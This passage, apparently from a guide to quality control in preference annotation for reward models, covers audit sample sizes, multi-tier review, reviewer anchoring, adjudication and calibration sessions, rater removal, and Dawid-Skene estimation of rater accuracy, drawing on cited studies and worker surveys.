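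Liu and colleagues also calculated the best that any decision rule could do with the inspected labels, even if it used the exact value of p for every pair, which no real auditor knows. On three of their four public datasets (PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra), the vendor would still have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater to reduce the combined risk of passing a careless rater and failing a careful one to a reasonable level. The number is much smaller on Skywork because most of its pairs have a clear winner.

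In their example, a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company assesses every rater weekly. If the expert inspects 300 of those labels at five minutes each, checking one rater takes 25 hours a week. The researchers call this infeasible and point out that a company with such a budget could pay the experts to label the data instead. They propose measuring self-consistency as a cheaper alternative. A vendor could also inspect 40 labels a week and pool them over two months, though it would be slow to notice a decline in a rater's work.

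The vendor also needs an estimate of c̄, because a low match rate can come from either low effort or unclear pairs. If two experts with similar tastes label the same pairs independently, their match rate with each other gives a rough value for c̄.

Small audits are more useful for finding out what a rater is doing wrong. If a misread instruction affects 30% of a rater's labels, a random sample of ten will include at least one affected label 97% of the time. An expert who also reads the rater's written reasons may spot the misunderstanding from that one label.

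### From the first rater to the client

In a tiered operation, a reviewer checks the first rater's labels, and a senior reviewer checks some of the reviewer's decisions. Finally, the client inspects a sample of the batch before accepting it.

*Argonaut* (Haas, Ansel and colleagues, 2015) describes such a hierarchy in unusual detail. The roughly 300 workers in this hierarchy extracted restaurant menus and other price lists from business websites. Unlike preference annotation, this work has correct answers, and a single price list may take an hour or more, but many of the management problems are similar.

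About 78% of the workers did the initial data entry, 12% were reviewers, and 10% were top-tier reviewers who mainly checked other reviewers. New workers studied a guide for several days, took a quiz, and then spent four weeks on trial while reviewers checked every task. Reviewers could correct the work or return it with comments so the worker could learn from the mistake. As someone's work improved, reviewers checked less of it.

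The company ranked workers by speed and by the error rate on their weaker tasks, and promoted and demoted them based on this ranking. It let the top 10% work up to 45 hours a week and limited the lowest-ranked workers to 10 hours. One manager, promoted from among the best reviewers, looked for misunderstandings that several workers shared and wrote new training material about them.

### What does a second review add?

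Reviewers fix errors, but they also change correct labels to wrong ones. Suppose 20% of the labels in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, and a reviewer fixes 60% of the errors but makes 5% of the correct labels wrong. The reviewer fixes 120 errors and introduces 40, which leaves 120 wrong labels and lowers the error rate from 20% to 12%.

| Stage | Errors fixed | Correct labels spoiled | Wrong labels remaining |
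|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | — | — | 200 |
| First review | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| Second identical review | 72 | 44 | 92 |
| Third identical review | 55 | 45 | 82 |

The error rate falls from 20% to 12%, and then to about 9%. If f is the share of errors that a reviewer fixes and s is the share of correct labels that the reviewer spoils, an error rate e becomes

(1 − f)e + s(1 − e)

after each review. Repeated reviews bring it towards s / (f + s), which here is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%. At that point, each reviewer adds as many errors as they remove. Halving the spoiling rate would lower this floor to 4%, whereas raising the repair rate from 60% to 80% would lower it only to about 6%.

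Reviewing a rater whose error rate is already below the floor will make the labels worse. If 5% of a rater's labels are wrong, this reviewer would raise that to almost 7%. The vendor therefore has a reason besides cost to review its best raters less often.

The table's figures for the second review are probably too optimistic for many projects. The errors that survive a first review may be harder to spot, and the second reviewer may share the first one's blind spots. If the second reviewer fixed only 30% of the remaining errors and still spoiled 5% of the correct labels, the error rate would rise from 12% to 12.8%. To keep it from rising, the second reviewer would have to fix about 37% of the remaining errors.

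Haas and colleagues tested whether review improved their price lists. For tasks where the first reviewer had changed at least 5% of the lines, two of the researchers compared the versions before and after that review, without knowing which was which. Of 71 tasks, 51 improved, 13 showed no clear difference, and seven got worse. In the worked example, by contrast, a quarter of the first reviewer's changes do harm. Reviewers probably make fewer harmful changes to price lists because a menu gives them firmer evidence than most preference pairs do.

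The researchers also looked at 39,180 tasks that had been reviewed twice. They took the fifth of tasks that changed most in each review and found that only about 25% of the tasks in one group were also in the other. Chance alone would give 20%, so the second reviewers mostly changed different tasks. This suggests that they noticed things the first reviewers had missed, although the researchers did not check whether their changes improved the work.

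The client can use the same error rates to plan an acceptance sample. Suppose it inspects 200 labels and rejects the batch if more than 24 are wrong. It would reject nearly every batch with a 20% error rate, about 45% of batches with a 12% rate, and about 7% of batches with a 9% rate. This works only if the client can tell a wrong label from an unpopular choice, so the sample needs enough clear pairs.

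### Reviewers who can see the first label

A reviewer can label a pair without seeing the first rater's answer (blind re-labelling), or can look at the answer and decide whether to keep it. The second method is quicker but makes anchoring more likely, which is the tendency to stay close to a value one has already seen.

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested this with five trained students who marked the grammar of 360 English sentences. For each sentence, one student started from scratch and a second reviewed that student's work. Two others reviewed the output of two different computer parsers, and the fifth judged the results. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the version they reviewed.

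The final versions stayed close to what the reviewers had seen. By the strictest measure, one parser was right on 82% of words when scored against the version that began as human work, and 89% when scored against the version that began as its own output. Where the final versions differed, the judges preferred the one that began with a person 57% to 64% of the time, so parser errors had survived review. Every reviewer could see the earlier answer, so the experiment compared different starting points but did not test blind review.

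The review form required the students to mark each line as approved or corrected so that they wouldn't skip any. They still showed anchoring, despite months of experience with the task.

In a larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. The researchers presented the figures as suggestions from an AI system but had prepared them by hand, with planted errors. People caught 82% of the mistyped numbers and about 77% of the numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that broke a definition in the instructions.

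They also rejected correct figures. One table required them to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% accepted the correct suggestion. A preference reviewer without the relevant expertise could similarly miss a subtle error in one label and wrongly change another that was correct. In the worked example, a reviewer who fixed 31% of errors and wrongly changed 5% of correct labels would reduce the error rate only from 20% to about 18%.

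Beck and colleagues told half of the participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. A preference platform could make reviewers similarly reluctant to correct labels if it required a justification for each correction but let them approve a label with one click. Asking for a short reason for either decision would make the effort more equal.

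A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants, on top of a £1.95 payment, had no clear effect. The task may have been too hard for more effort to help. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more of the errors, but everyone saw suggestions, so the study can't show how well participants would have done without them.

Automated reviewers can be anchored as well. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged 222 messages that another model had misclassified. It corrected about 22% of the errors when it did not receive the old label and 11% when it did. On another 219 messages, adding a false label to the input lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%.

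People do not always accept the labels they are shown. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw suggested labels corrected many of them, and they were more accurate and agreed more often than students who saw none. Seeing the same suggestions could explain some of the extra agreement, but not the better accuracy. Visible labels may therefore help when most of them are right and the reviewer knows enough to challenge the rest.

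Knowing who the rater is can also influence a reviewer. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers who go through one person's work at a time quickly form an opinion of that person. It also says that review can be almost as tedious as annotation and that people tend to avoid the effort. Mixing several raters' labels in one queue and hiding their names would address the bias, but it wouldn't make review less tedious.

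Blind re-labelling is better for measuring a rater, but many of the disagreements it produces are not errors, because careful people often choose differently. If the reviewer overrules the rater whenever they disagree, the reviewer's taste replaces the rater's and the data may be no better. A vendor can measure agreement by having the reviewer choose blind, then look for mistakes by revealing the rater's choice and reasons and asking whether a careful person could defend that choice. The vendor settles any remaining conflicts in a separate step.

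### Sending reviewers where the errors are

In a random audit, reviewers spend much of their time on correct labels. In targeted review, a model predicts which items contain the most errors and sends those to a reviewer.

Haas and colleagues trained a model on price lists that reviewers had already checked, to predict how much a reviewer would change. Its inputs included how long the task took, the time of day, and the worker's recent record. The researchers compared it with random checks on tasks held out of training. The model could also send some tasks for a second review.

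| Reviews as a share of all tasks | Extra errors caught, compared with random checks |
|---|---|
| 20% | 118% |
| 40% | 54% |
| 60% | 35% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 100% | 16% |

The advantage is largest when reviewers can check only a few tasks. However, the researchers counted every line that a reviewer changed as an error caught. Their small blind comparison suggests that most substantial changes were improvements, but the figures also include harmful and pointless changes. At one stage, the system also counted reviewers' edits to workers' comments as errors. A preference team must also decide what counts as a correction, for example whether moving a label from "slightly better" to "better" does.

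Task characteristics predicted errors better than worker characteristics did. The researchers suggest that the weakest workers had already left and that some price lists were much harder than others. A preference vendor with a stable team might find the same. If so, it should send more long or technical pairs for review instead of focusing on a few raters.

One way to target audits is to review preference labels that contradict an existing reward model. This catches some careless choices, but it also flags labels that reflect unusual tastes and misses any error that the rater and the model share. If reviewers then tend to agree with the model, the next reward model will learn more of the old one's biases.

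The vendor therefore also needs a random sample. With a budget to review 30% of tasks, Haas and colleagues would let the model choose 25% and pick the other 5% at random. They trained later versions of the model only on the random sample, because the tasks the model chose contained unusually many errors.

The random sample also shows the overall error rate. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong in the targeted quarter of a batch and 6% are wrong in the rest. The overall rate is 12%, but a supervisor who looked only at the targeted reviews would see 30%. In a batch of 10,000 labels, a random sample of 500 would estimate the overall rate to within about three percentage points.

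### How platforms staff, pay and time review

Haas and colleagues paid entry-level workers a fixed amount per task. They paid reviewers by the hour, at a higher rate than a typical entry-level worker earned, because they wanted reviewers to take the time to give useful feedback. Reviewers paid per item would have a reason to approve work quickly, since approving it takes less time than correcting it.

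Individual accounts from current platforms describe less favourable arrangements, though nobody has shown how typical they are. In the essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe relays the experience of a friend who produced mathematics data for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every question and answer. According to the essay, half of the tasks workers received were reviews, for which Outlier paid $25 an hour instead of the advertised $50. If so, the platform gave its contractors a financial reason to treat reviewing as less important than producing data.

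The essay adds that Outlier forbade workers from talking to one another on the platform. In the price-list operation, each task had a conversation box where the worker and reviewer could discuss it. Without a channel like this, a reviewer can't ask why a rater chose a surprising response, and the rater can't learn from the correction.

An anonymous contractor in Port Elizabeth, South Africa, writes on Glassdoor's *What is overtime like at Outlier AI?* that people start as "attempters" and become reviewers after working enough hours, without an automatic pay rise. Promotion by hours worked would select people who stay and may therefore have more experience, but it wouldn't show whether they can recognise a bad label.

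In 2026, the news site Bianet interviewed a communications specialist, under the name Victoria, who did evaluation work for a leading AI laboratory through a talent broker. She said that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she was not paid for tasks that ran over. Team leads rarely answered questions about changing guidelines, and her colleagues worried that one poorly rated task could end their contracts. Under those conditions, raters might choose whatever they expect a reviewer to approve, which would raise their agreement with reviewers without improving their judgement.

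### Checking the reviewers

A vendor can test reviewers by adding gold items to their queue, some with the right label and some with the wrong one. The share of wrong labels that a reviewer corrects estimates f, and the share of right labels that the reviewer changes estimates s. With 50 wrong labels, an estimate of 60% for f has a margin of error of about 14 points. The vendor needs more items with right labels, because s is small and has a large effect on the floor. With 200 of these items, an estimate of 5% for s has a margin of error of about three points. The vendor must remove the planted labels before anyone trains on the data.

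These tests have the same weaknesses as gold items for raters, so senior reviewers should also re-label a random sample of ordinary pairs blind, including pairs where the reviewer approved the first label. If they check only corrections, they will miss the errors that reviewers let through.

An auditor's mistakes also distort the assessment of raters, because the match rate depends on the effort of both. If the auditor's effort rate is 0.9 but the vendor assumes it is 1, the vendor will estimate a fully careful rater's effort at 0.9. Liu and colleagues ask how to assess the auditor but do not solve the problem.

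Statistics offices faced this problem long before reward models existed. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, describes how staff turned written census answers into occupation and industry codes. For the 1970 census, expert coders set the "true" codes for a sample, and by that standard 13.5% of the occupation codes were wrong even after the office's routine checks. But when five experts coded the same material twice, they often contradicted themselves. Lyberg found this disturbing because such experts had set the "true" codes, and some of the apparent errors in the census may have been the experts' own.

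He describes one practical solution, which is to have three or more experts code each item independently and treat the majority's choice as true. If each expert is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of three will be wrong about 3% of the time. But experts who learned from the same faulty instructions will often make the same mistake, so the vendor should include at least one person from outside the team that trains its reviewers.

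## How are disagreements settled, and what do calibration sessions change?

When raters or reviewers give the same pair different labels, someone has to decide what goes into the training data. The final label can depend on the adjudication rule, even if everyone keeps their original opinion.

### Five labels on one pair

Suppose a user asks how to save £1,800 in a year. The first response gives a detailed plan with tips for cutting bills, but it recommends saving £130 a month, which adds up to only £1,560. The second response gives the right figure, £150 a month, in two sentences.

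Five raters label the pair. Two choose the first response for its tips and don't notice that it gets the sum wrong. A third chooses the first response after a glance because it is longer. The fourth chooses the second response because of the first one's error, and the fifth chooses it because they like short answers.

| Rule | Result | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | First response | The size of the split, and the one vote that reflects the error |
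| Two raters, plus an extra one if they conflict | First response 70% of the time, second 30% | The votes nobody collected, and any dissent among the rest |
| Expert ruling | Second response, if the expert checks the sum | All five votes |
| Discussion to consensus | Probably the second response, once someone points out the error | The original split, and any preference for detail |
| Keeping every vote | 60% for the first response | The raters' reasons, unless they wrote them down |

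Under majority voting, a 3–2 split produces the same label as a 5–0 vote. If 60% of careful annotators prefer one response and five of them vote independently, the majority will choose it about 68% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this raises the gap between the two responses' scores from 0.41 to 0.77. If 80% prefer it, the majority will choose it 94% of the time, and the gap rises from 1.4 to 2.8. A reward model trained on majority labels would learn preferences about twice as strong as the annotators' own. This helps if the minority votes were mistakes, but is misleading if they reflect taste.

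The extra-rater rule always gives the same result as a majority vote among three people, because two matching labels are already a majority. It costs less, since the vendor skips the third label whenever the first two match. But two raters picked at random from the five above would match 40% of the time, and the record would then show unanimous agreement.

An expert ruling is most useful when there is something to check, such as the monthly sum. If both sums had been right, the expert would have had to choose between a long answer and a short one by taste, overriding the preferences of five people. A written reason from the expert would show whether the ruling was a matter of taste.

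A developer who keeps every vote can train the reward model towards a 60% preference instead of a single winner. However, five votes give only a rough estimate of the share of careful people who prefer the first response. A 3–2 split is compatible with anything from about 15% to 95%, and here one of the votes came from someone who barely looked. The developer could also drop contested pairs, which raises agreement but doesn't necessarily improve the reward model.

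### Letting the raters argue

Discussion is attractive because the rater who noticed the wrong sum can tell the others. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied when such discussion settles a dispute. They had 316 people from the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk discuss short texts. Some were product reviews that might be sarcastic. Others were sentences that might show that a person had lived or died in a particular place. The second task had official guidelines and, for 25 of the 40 sentences, a known answer.

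Workers first classified ten texts alone. The software then put them in groups of three so that each disputed text had one dissenter, and the groups discussed these texts in a written chat under pseudonyms. Everyone had to explain their choice and return an hour later for a second round. Each person then chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable", without seeing the others' final choices until the next stage.

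On the sentences with known answers, workers were more accurate after discussion than before. They were also more accurate than two small comparison groups, of 24 and 26 people, who reconsidered their answers without discussion. One of these groups saw how others had voted, which made no detectable difference, so the arguments seem to have mattered more than knowing that someone disagreed. However, the researchers left "irresolvable" answers out of the accuracy score. If people chose that option for sentences they would otherwise have got wrong, the score overstates the benefit of discussion.

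Groups were less likely to settle on one label when their members blamed the disagreement on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. The sarcasm groups did not settle at a significantly different rate from the others, so the members' own reasons predicted agreement better than the type of task did. A preference vendor could ask raters why they think they disagree, then send disputes over facts to discussion and keep the raters' votes in disputes over taste.

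Two other results are harder to interpret. Groups split two against one settled their disagreements less often than groups split one against one, but the one-against-one groups existed only because a member had dropped out, so they may have differed in other ways. Groups whose members wrote similar amounts settled less often than groups in which one person wrote much more. Where the correct answer was known, groups with more equal contributions were also less likely to settle on it. Perhaps a knowledgeable person had more to explain, or perhaps long exchanges occurred mostly on the hardest sentences.

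### Pressure to agree

A group can reach consensus because the arguments were good or because someone got tired of arguing, and the final labels look the same in either case. Schaekermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which people changed their opinions for reasons ranging from real agreement to appeasement.

The researchers tested for groupthink, the tendency to suppress dissent and follow the group, in groups that began split two to one. These groups settled on the majority's answer about half the time, and the researchers conclude that their procedure discourages groupthink. This is weak evidence, because the other half included groups that never settled, and no group worked without the "irresolvable" option for comparison. The researchers also offered 50 cents for each case in which the whole group chose the expert's answer, so a lone dissenter had a small financial reason to give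 in.

Other parts of the design would also be useful to a vendor. Private final votes make it easier to keep a minority opinion, and the "irresolvable" option means that nobody has to pretend to agree. The researchers also gave extra texts to workers who had fewer than ten disputes, so that people couldn't shorten their work by guessing the popular answer at the start. Raters who must attend an unpaid or tedious meeting after every disagreement have the same incentive to guess.

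The vendor should also keep each rater's labels from before the discussion, because they show who changed their mind and how often. If one rater gives way to the same colleague on nearly every pair, whatever the subject, the consensus labels may reflect only the colleague's opinion.

### Does a long argument teach anything?

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a back-and-forth discussion works better than reading one opposing argument. Crowdworkers judged whether 23 difficult sentences showed that a person had lived somewhere. The rules for this are more complicated than they sound. For example, a national official counts as living in the country, but a city official doesn't count as living in the city.

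Thirty-eight workers in the discussion condition first answered alone, then chatted one-to-one with people who had given the opposite answer. Twelve workers in the comparison condition read a written argument for the opposite answer and could change their own. All had passed the same kind of training and quiz. Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points with discussion and by 6.8 points with the single argument. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the comparison group was small.

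A second experiment used a word game with seven to ten possible answers per question. Twelve workers improved from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion. The experiment had no comparison group, and the researchers had chosen questions on which expert testers agreed there was one best answer. Few preference pairs have such a clear answer, so the result supports discussing mathematics or factual errors, but it doesn't suggest that raters will come to agree on which of two poems is better.

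Discussion was also slow: each chat about the sentences took about 225 seconds of worker time on average, compared with about 14 seconds for reading and reconsidering. Chen and colleagues think that letting people reply later, instead of waiting for each other online, would reduce the cost. They acknowledge that for ordinary training data it may be cheaper to skip most quality control and buy more labels. They recommend argument for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions.

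The workers then answered new questions alone. On the sentence task, accuracy was 66.7% for people who had neither discussed nor reconsidered, 69.3% after single arguments and 73.9% after discussion. The differences were not statistically significant, and each person answered only four new questions. Discussion clearly improved answers to the disputed questions, but the experiment can't show whether it made people better at answering new ones.

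### A calibration session, step by step

The main purpose of a calibration session is to improve later labels. The leader first chooses perhaps 15 pairs the raters haven't seen, including a few clear ones and several that resemble recent disputes. Each rater labels the pairs alone and writes a sentence explaining each choice, because if the raters talk first, the leader won't know who misunderstood what.

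The leader then reveals the votes and begins with the pairs that divided the group most. Trainers used this order in *When less is more*, a project on assessing teams of students. A week before the assessment, they sent the assessors a training video and a rating scale. At a one-hour meeting, the assessors gave independent ratings and then discussed the items with the largest differences until they reached consensus.

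During the discussion, raters explain their choices and point to the relevant parts of the responses. The leader can ask the minority to speak first, so that the majority doesn't settle the matter before hearing them. On the savings pair, the rater who checked the sum would point to the £130. The rater who skimmed would have little to say, which would suggest that their choice had little basis.

The session leader then decides whether to make a ruling. If the instructions already require correct sums, the leader can tell the raters who missed the error that they made a mistake. If the instructions don't explain how to weigh a wrong sum against useful tips, the developer has to decide. If the raters disagree only about length, the leader can let both choices stand, since a ruling would turn a matter of taste into policy.

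The leader adds each ruling, with its reason, to a shared set of examples. Short names make rules easier to cite. In early trials by Chen and colleagues, workers referred to the instructions in confusing ways. The researchers then gave their five rules short names, and workers used the names in 70% of discussions. Citing a rule did not make a pair of workers more likely to agree, so the names may help mainly by saving time.

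Finally, the raters label new pairs alone. Repeating the old pairs would mostly test whether they remember the rulings. The new set must also be about as difficult as the first, because easier pairs would raise agreement even if the session had no effect. One solution is to prepare two sets and have half the raters start with one and half with the other.

Examination boards use a similar routine for essays. Markers practise on papers that senior markers have already scored, and supervisors re-read some of their work once live marking begins.

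### Evidence from appraising employees and students

Researchers have studied rater training for much longer in workplaces than in preference annotation. Frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed for people who appraise employees, closely resembles a calibration session. The trainer explains what good and bad performance look like on each quality, the raters practise scoring examples, and the trainer then explains what score each example deserves.

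Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the results of earlier studies on four kinds of training, including this one. Another kind, observation training, teaches raters to observe behaviour closely, for example by keeping notes. Woehr and Huffcutt found that it improved rating accuracy by 0.77 standard deviations and observation accuracy by 0.49, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (2019). If accuracy follows a normal curve, the first figure means that the average trained rater is more accurate than about 78% of untrained ones. However, few studies have tested observation training, and at least one was inconclusive.

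In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) included more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training does improve accuracy. The gains depended on how accuracy was defined. Borman's differential accuracy, which shows whether a rater ranks people correctly on each quality, was among the measures that improved most. This is encouraging for preference annotation, where a rater has to rank two responses but doesn't need to score either one correctly.

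Some of the benefit may come from practice alone. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) point out that earlier studies often lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easy for training to look effective. They tested the parts of the training separately against a stricter control group. Practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice improved it further. The training content raised agreement between raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

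If the same holds for preference annotation, a session in which a leader talks through the guidelines could raise agreement between raters without improving their labels. The time would be better spent having raters judge more pairs and telling them where they went wrong.

Studies of medical examiners have had mixed results. The review *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (2026) describes a 2014 experiment by Weitz and colleagues in which 21 doctors scored videos of medical students. Some had attended a 90-minute workshop where they scored and discussed four videos. The workshop made no measurable difference to accuracy, judged against an expert panel's scores, but the trained doctors marked more strictly. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Greater strictness would matter less in a preference task, because a rater who marks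 both responses down equally still picks the same winner.

Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, found that training helped in a randomised trial with 36 physical therapists who had never assessed this kind of examination. One group trained online in 90-minute sessions, and the other studied only the marking guide. The trained group's scores were closer to the correct ones after the training and at a later follow-up. This result may differ from the doctors' because the training was longer or the raters were inexperienced, among other possible reasons.

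### Misunderstanding or convention?

A calibration session can raise agreement by correcting a misunderstanding. If some raters thought that "helpful" meant "long", their labels will improve once they know what the developer meant. But a session can also teach an arbitrary convention, such as "if both responses are correct, choose the shorter one". Raters who follow this rule can agree perfectly on pairs where careful people have no common preference.

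The vendor can tell these cases apart by having outside experts label the re-test pairs. The experts should know the task and the original instructions but must not have attended the session or read the rulings. The table shows what would happen in four simple cases if everyone is careful. In the first, 30% of raters misread the instructions before the session and lean towards the less popular response as strongly as the others lean towards the popular one.

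| What the session does | Agreement among raters, before and after | Match between raters and outside experts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the misreading, on pairs with p = 0.9 | 55%, then 82% | 63%, then 82% |
| Teaches "choose the shorter", where careful people split evenly | 50%, then 100% | 50%, then 50% |
| Teaches "choose the shorter", where 60% prefer the longer | 52%, then 100% | 52%, then 40% |
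| Teaches "choose the longer", where 60% prefer the longer | 52%, then 100% | 52%, then 60% |

In the last row, the raters match the experts more often even though they have learned only a shortcut. The vendor therefore needs at least two experts, so that it can also measure how often the experts agree with each other. Once the misreading is gone, raters agree with one another 82% of the time, as often as the experts do. After the session on length, the raters agree on every pair while the experts agree on about half, which suggests that the raters are following a shared rule.

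Detecting a large effect takes fairly few comparisons between a rater and an expert. An increase in the match rate from 63% to 82% would usually show up with about 80 comparisons before the session and 80 after it. An increase from 66% to 71% would need about 1,350 before and 1,350 after. Since practice alone can improve accuracy, the vendor should also have some raters spend the same time labeling practice pairs instead of attending the session.

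The choice of expert also matters. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, a study of how trainee doctors teach, a measure of agreement between raters rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training, and exact agreement with an expert's rating improved by 36%. The improved agreement with the expert seems to be stronger evidence that training corrected a misunderstanding than higher agreement between raters alone. But if the expert helped write the training, the raters could have come to agree with the expert by learning that person's habits.

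Outside experts can't settle whether a convention is worth having. A developer may want short answers even though most people like long ones, and a calibration session is a reasonable way to teach raters this policy. The resulting labels measure how well raters apply the policy, so the developer shouldn't treat them as evidence of what people prefer.

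## When should a rater be removed or given less weight?

Calibration can correct a misunderstanding, but some raters will still produce poor labels. A vendor can remove them, give their labels less weight, or change how it pays them. Its measure of quality is imperfect, so the vendor will keep some careless raters and penalise some careful ones.

### How many careful raters does a test flag?

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 raters, of whom 950 are fully careful and 50 guess on 40% of their items. The vendor uses the 20-item gold test described earlier, which flags 71% of the careless raters and 1.6% of the careful ones. It flags about 35 careless raters and 15 careful ones, so three in ten flagged raters are careful. This share depends heavily on what fraction of raters are careless.

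| Careless raters among 1,000 | Careless raters flagged | Careful raters flagged | Careful share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 16 | 69% |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 30% |
| 200 | 142 | 13 | 8% |

A removal rule that works well on a new crowd in which many raters guess may remove mostly good raters from a team whose worst members are already gone.

If everyone in the main example does the same amount of work, removing the 50 or so flagged raters cuts the share of guessed labels from 2% to about 0.6%, but it also cuts the vendor's workforce by 5%. A flagged rater has a 70% chance of being careless, so removal is worthwhile only if losing a careful rater does less than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much harm as keeping a careless one. Losing a careful rater means training a replacement, who may turn out to be careless, and losing any sound labels that the vendor deletes. The rater also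 loses income, which counts as harm even though it won't appear in the vendor's accounts.

Repeating the test every week makes the problem worse. Over ten tests, 15% of the careful raters, roughly 140 people, fail at least once, and so do nearly all of the 50 careless raters. If the vendor removed raters after their first failure, almost three-quarters of those removed would be careful.

### Pool the evidence and warn people first

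The vendor can avoid most of these mistakes by adding up each rater's scores over five weekly tests, which give 100 answers per rater. Flagging everyone who fails at least one of the five tests would wrongly flag about 74 careful raters, while flagging only those with 88 or fewer correct answers out of 100 would wrongly flag about four and still catch nearly all the careless ones.

An emergency rule for very low scores would keep a guesser from working the full five weeks. Someone who guesses on every item will score 12 or less out of 20 about 87% of the time, while a fully careful rater will do so about three times in a million.

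Pooling doesn't help careful raters who fail because the answer key is wrong, so an expert should look at the items they missed before the vendor removes them or gives them less weight.

Liu and colleagues describe a test of raters' effort that uses two limits. In their example, the company wants raters to judge 95% of items with care and penalises those below 80%. Raters who seem to fall between these limits are good candidates for a warning or more training.

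A warning followed by a second test also protects careful raters. If the roughly 50 people in the first example took a new 20-item test, it would flag about 25 careless raters again and probably none of the careful ones. About ten careless raters would pass, but the vendor can keep testing them. If the warning makes some careless raters more careful, the vendor saves the cost of replacing them.

### What workers say about scores and suspensions

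AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them, conducted between April and July 2025. Only 14% said the standards for keeping their job were completely clear, while half called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. The report puts the share who had been suspended at 31%, but also describes it as nearly a quarter. Of the suspended workers, 88% received no pay during their suspension.

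The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also did many kinds of data work, including content moderation and rating search results. The figures show that some data workers lose access without understanding why, but not how often vendors suspend preference raters.

The platform Outlier suspended one former worker for violating community guidelines, and its support team replied with what looked like a template. After three months without work, the worker was reinstated with a manager's help and concluded that an automatic flag had caused the suspension. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said they had to appeal after a reviewer without that expertise marked down their response. Managers often advised workers to raise their average by doing more good work instead of dealing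 with the appeal.

Some of the standards may also be unrealistic. A worker for the contractor GlobalLogic said that workers had to be 97% accurate and that the guidelines did not cover the range of responses they had to rate. If careful raters match the answer key on 95% of gold items, about 74% of them would score below 97% on a 100-item test.

Low scores can also come from the way a vendor organises the work, and replacing the rater does not fix that. Among respondents whose tasks had an estimated completion time, more than half said the time was often too short to work accurately. Only 13% of all respondents said they never received tasks they lacked adequate training for.

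Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, said that platforms withhold reasons to avoid helping scammers. The concern is fair, because a list of missed gold items would help raters recognise them. But a vendor can tell a rater the score, the pass mark, the number of items and the type of mistake. An appeal could then consist of new gold items and a review by someone who did not make the original decision. With 15 careful raters among every 50 flagged, the vendor should expect many appeals to succeed.

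### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Removing a rater also wastes useful labels. On a close pair, a label from a rater who guesses on 40% of items contains about a third as much information as a careful rater's (0.6², or 0.36). The vendor could keep the label and give it less weight, but would first need to know how accurate the rater is.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. Their method, motivated by errors in medical records, alternates between estimating the correct labels and estimating each rater's accuracy.

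Suppose raters A, B and C all judge many pairs that have a right answer. Their true accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%, their mistakes are unrelated, and the first response is right half the time. The vendor doesn't know these accuracies, so it starts with a majority vote on each pair.

The vendor compares each rater with the majority and gets accuracies of 88%, 86% and 70%. Rater C's figure is too high because C's own vote helps decide the majority.

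The software then uses these accuracies to re-estimate which response in each pair is right. When A picks the first response and B and C pick the second, the first response now has a 34% chance of being right. The software then recalculates the accuracies with partial credit, so on this pair A gets 0.34 of a point, and B and C get 0.66 each. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

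| Rater | Accuracy against the majority | After one round | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| B | 86% | 84% | 80% |
| C | 70% | 63% | 60% |

A's estimate falls before it rises, and convergence takes many rounds. Dawid and Skene themselves called the procedure "slow but sure".

With the final estimates, A's choice has a 60% chance of being right, even though two people voted against it. The calculation compares 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4, the case where A is right and the others are wrong, with 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6, the reverse. As *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains, this amounts to a weighted vote. A rater with accuracy a has a weight of

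ln(a / (1 − a))

This gives A a weight of 2.20, B 1.39 and C 0.41. A rater at 50% has no weight at all.

The full Dawid-Skene model is more detailed. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often they choose each answer for each possible right answer. With two possible answers, this takes two numbers per rater, which can reveal someone who favours the left side of the screen. An eight-step preference scale would take 56 numbers per rater. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) says that the full model often overfits small datasets, and it also describes the version used in the example, which has one accuracy per rater.

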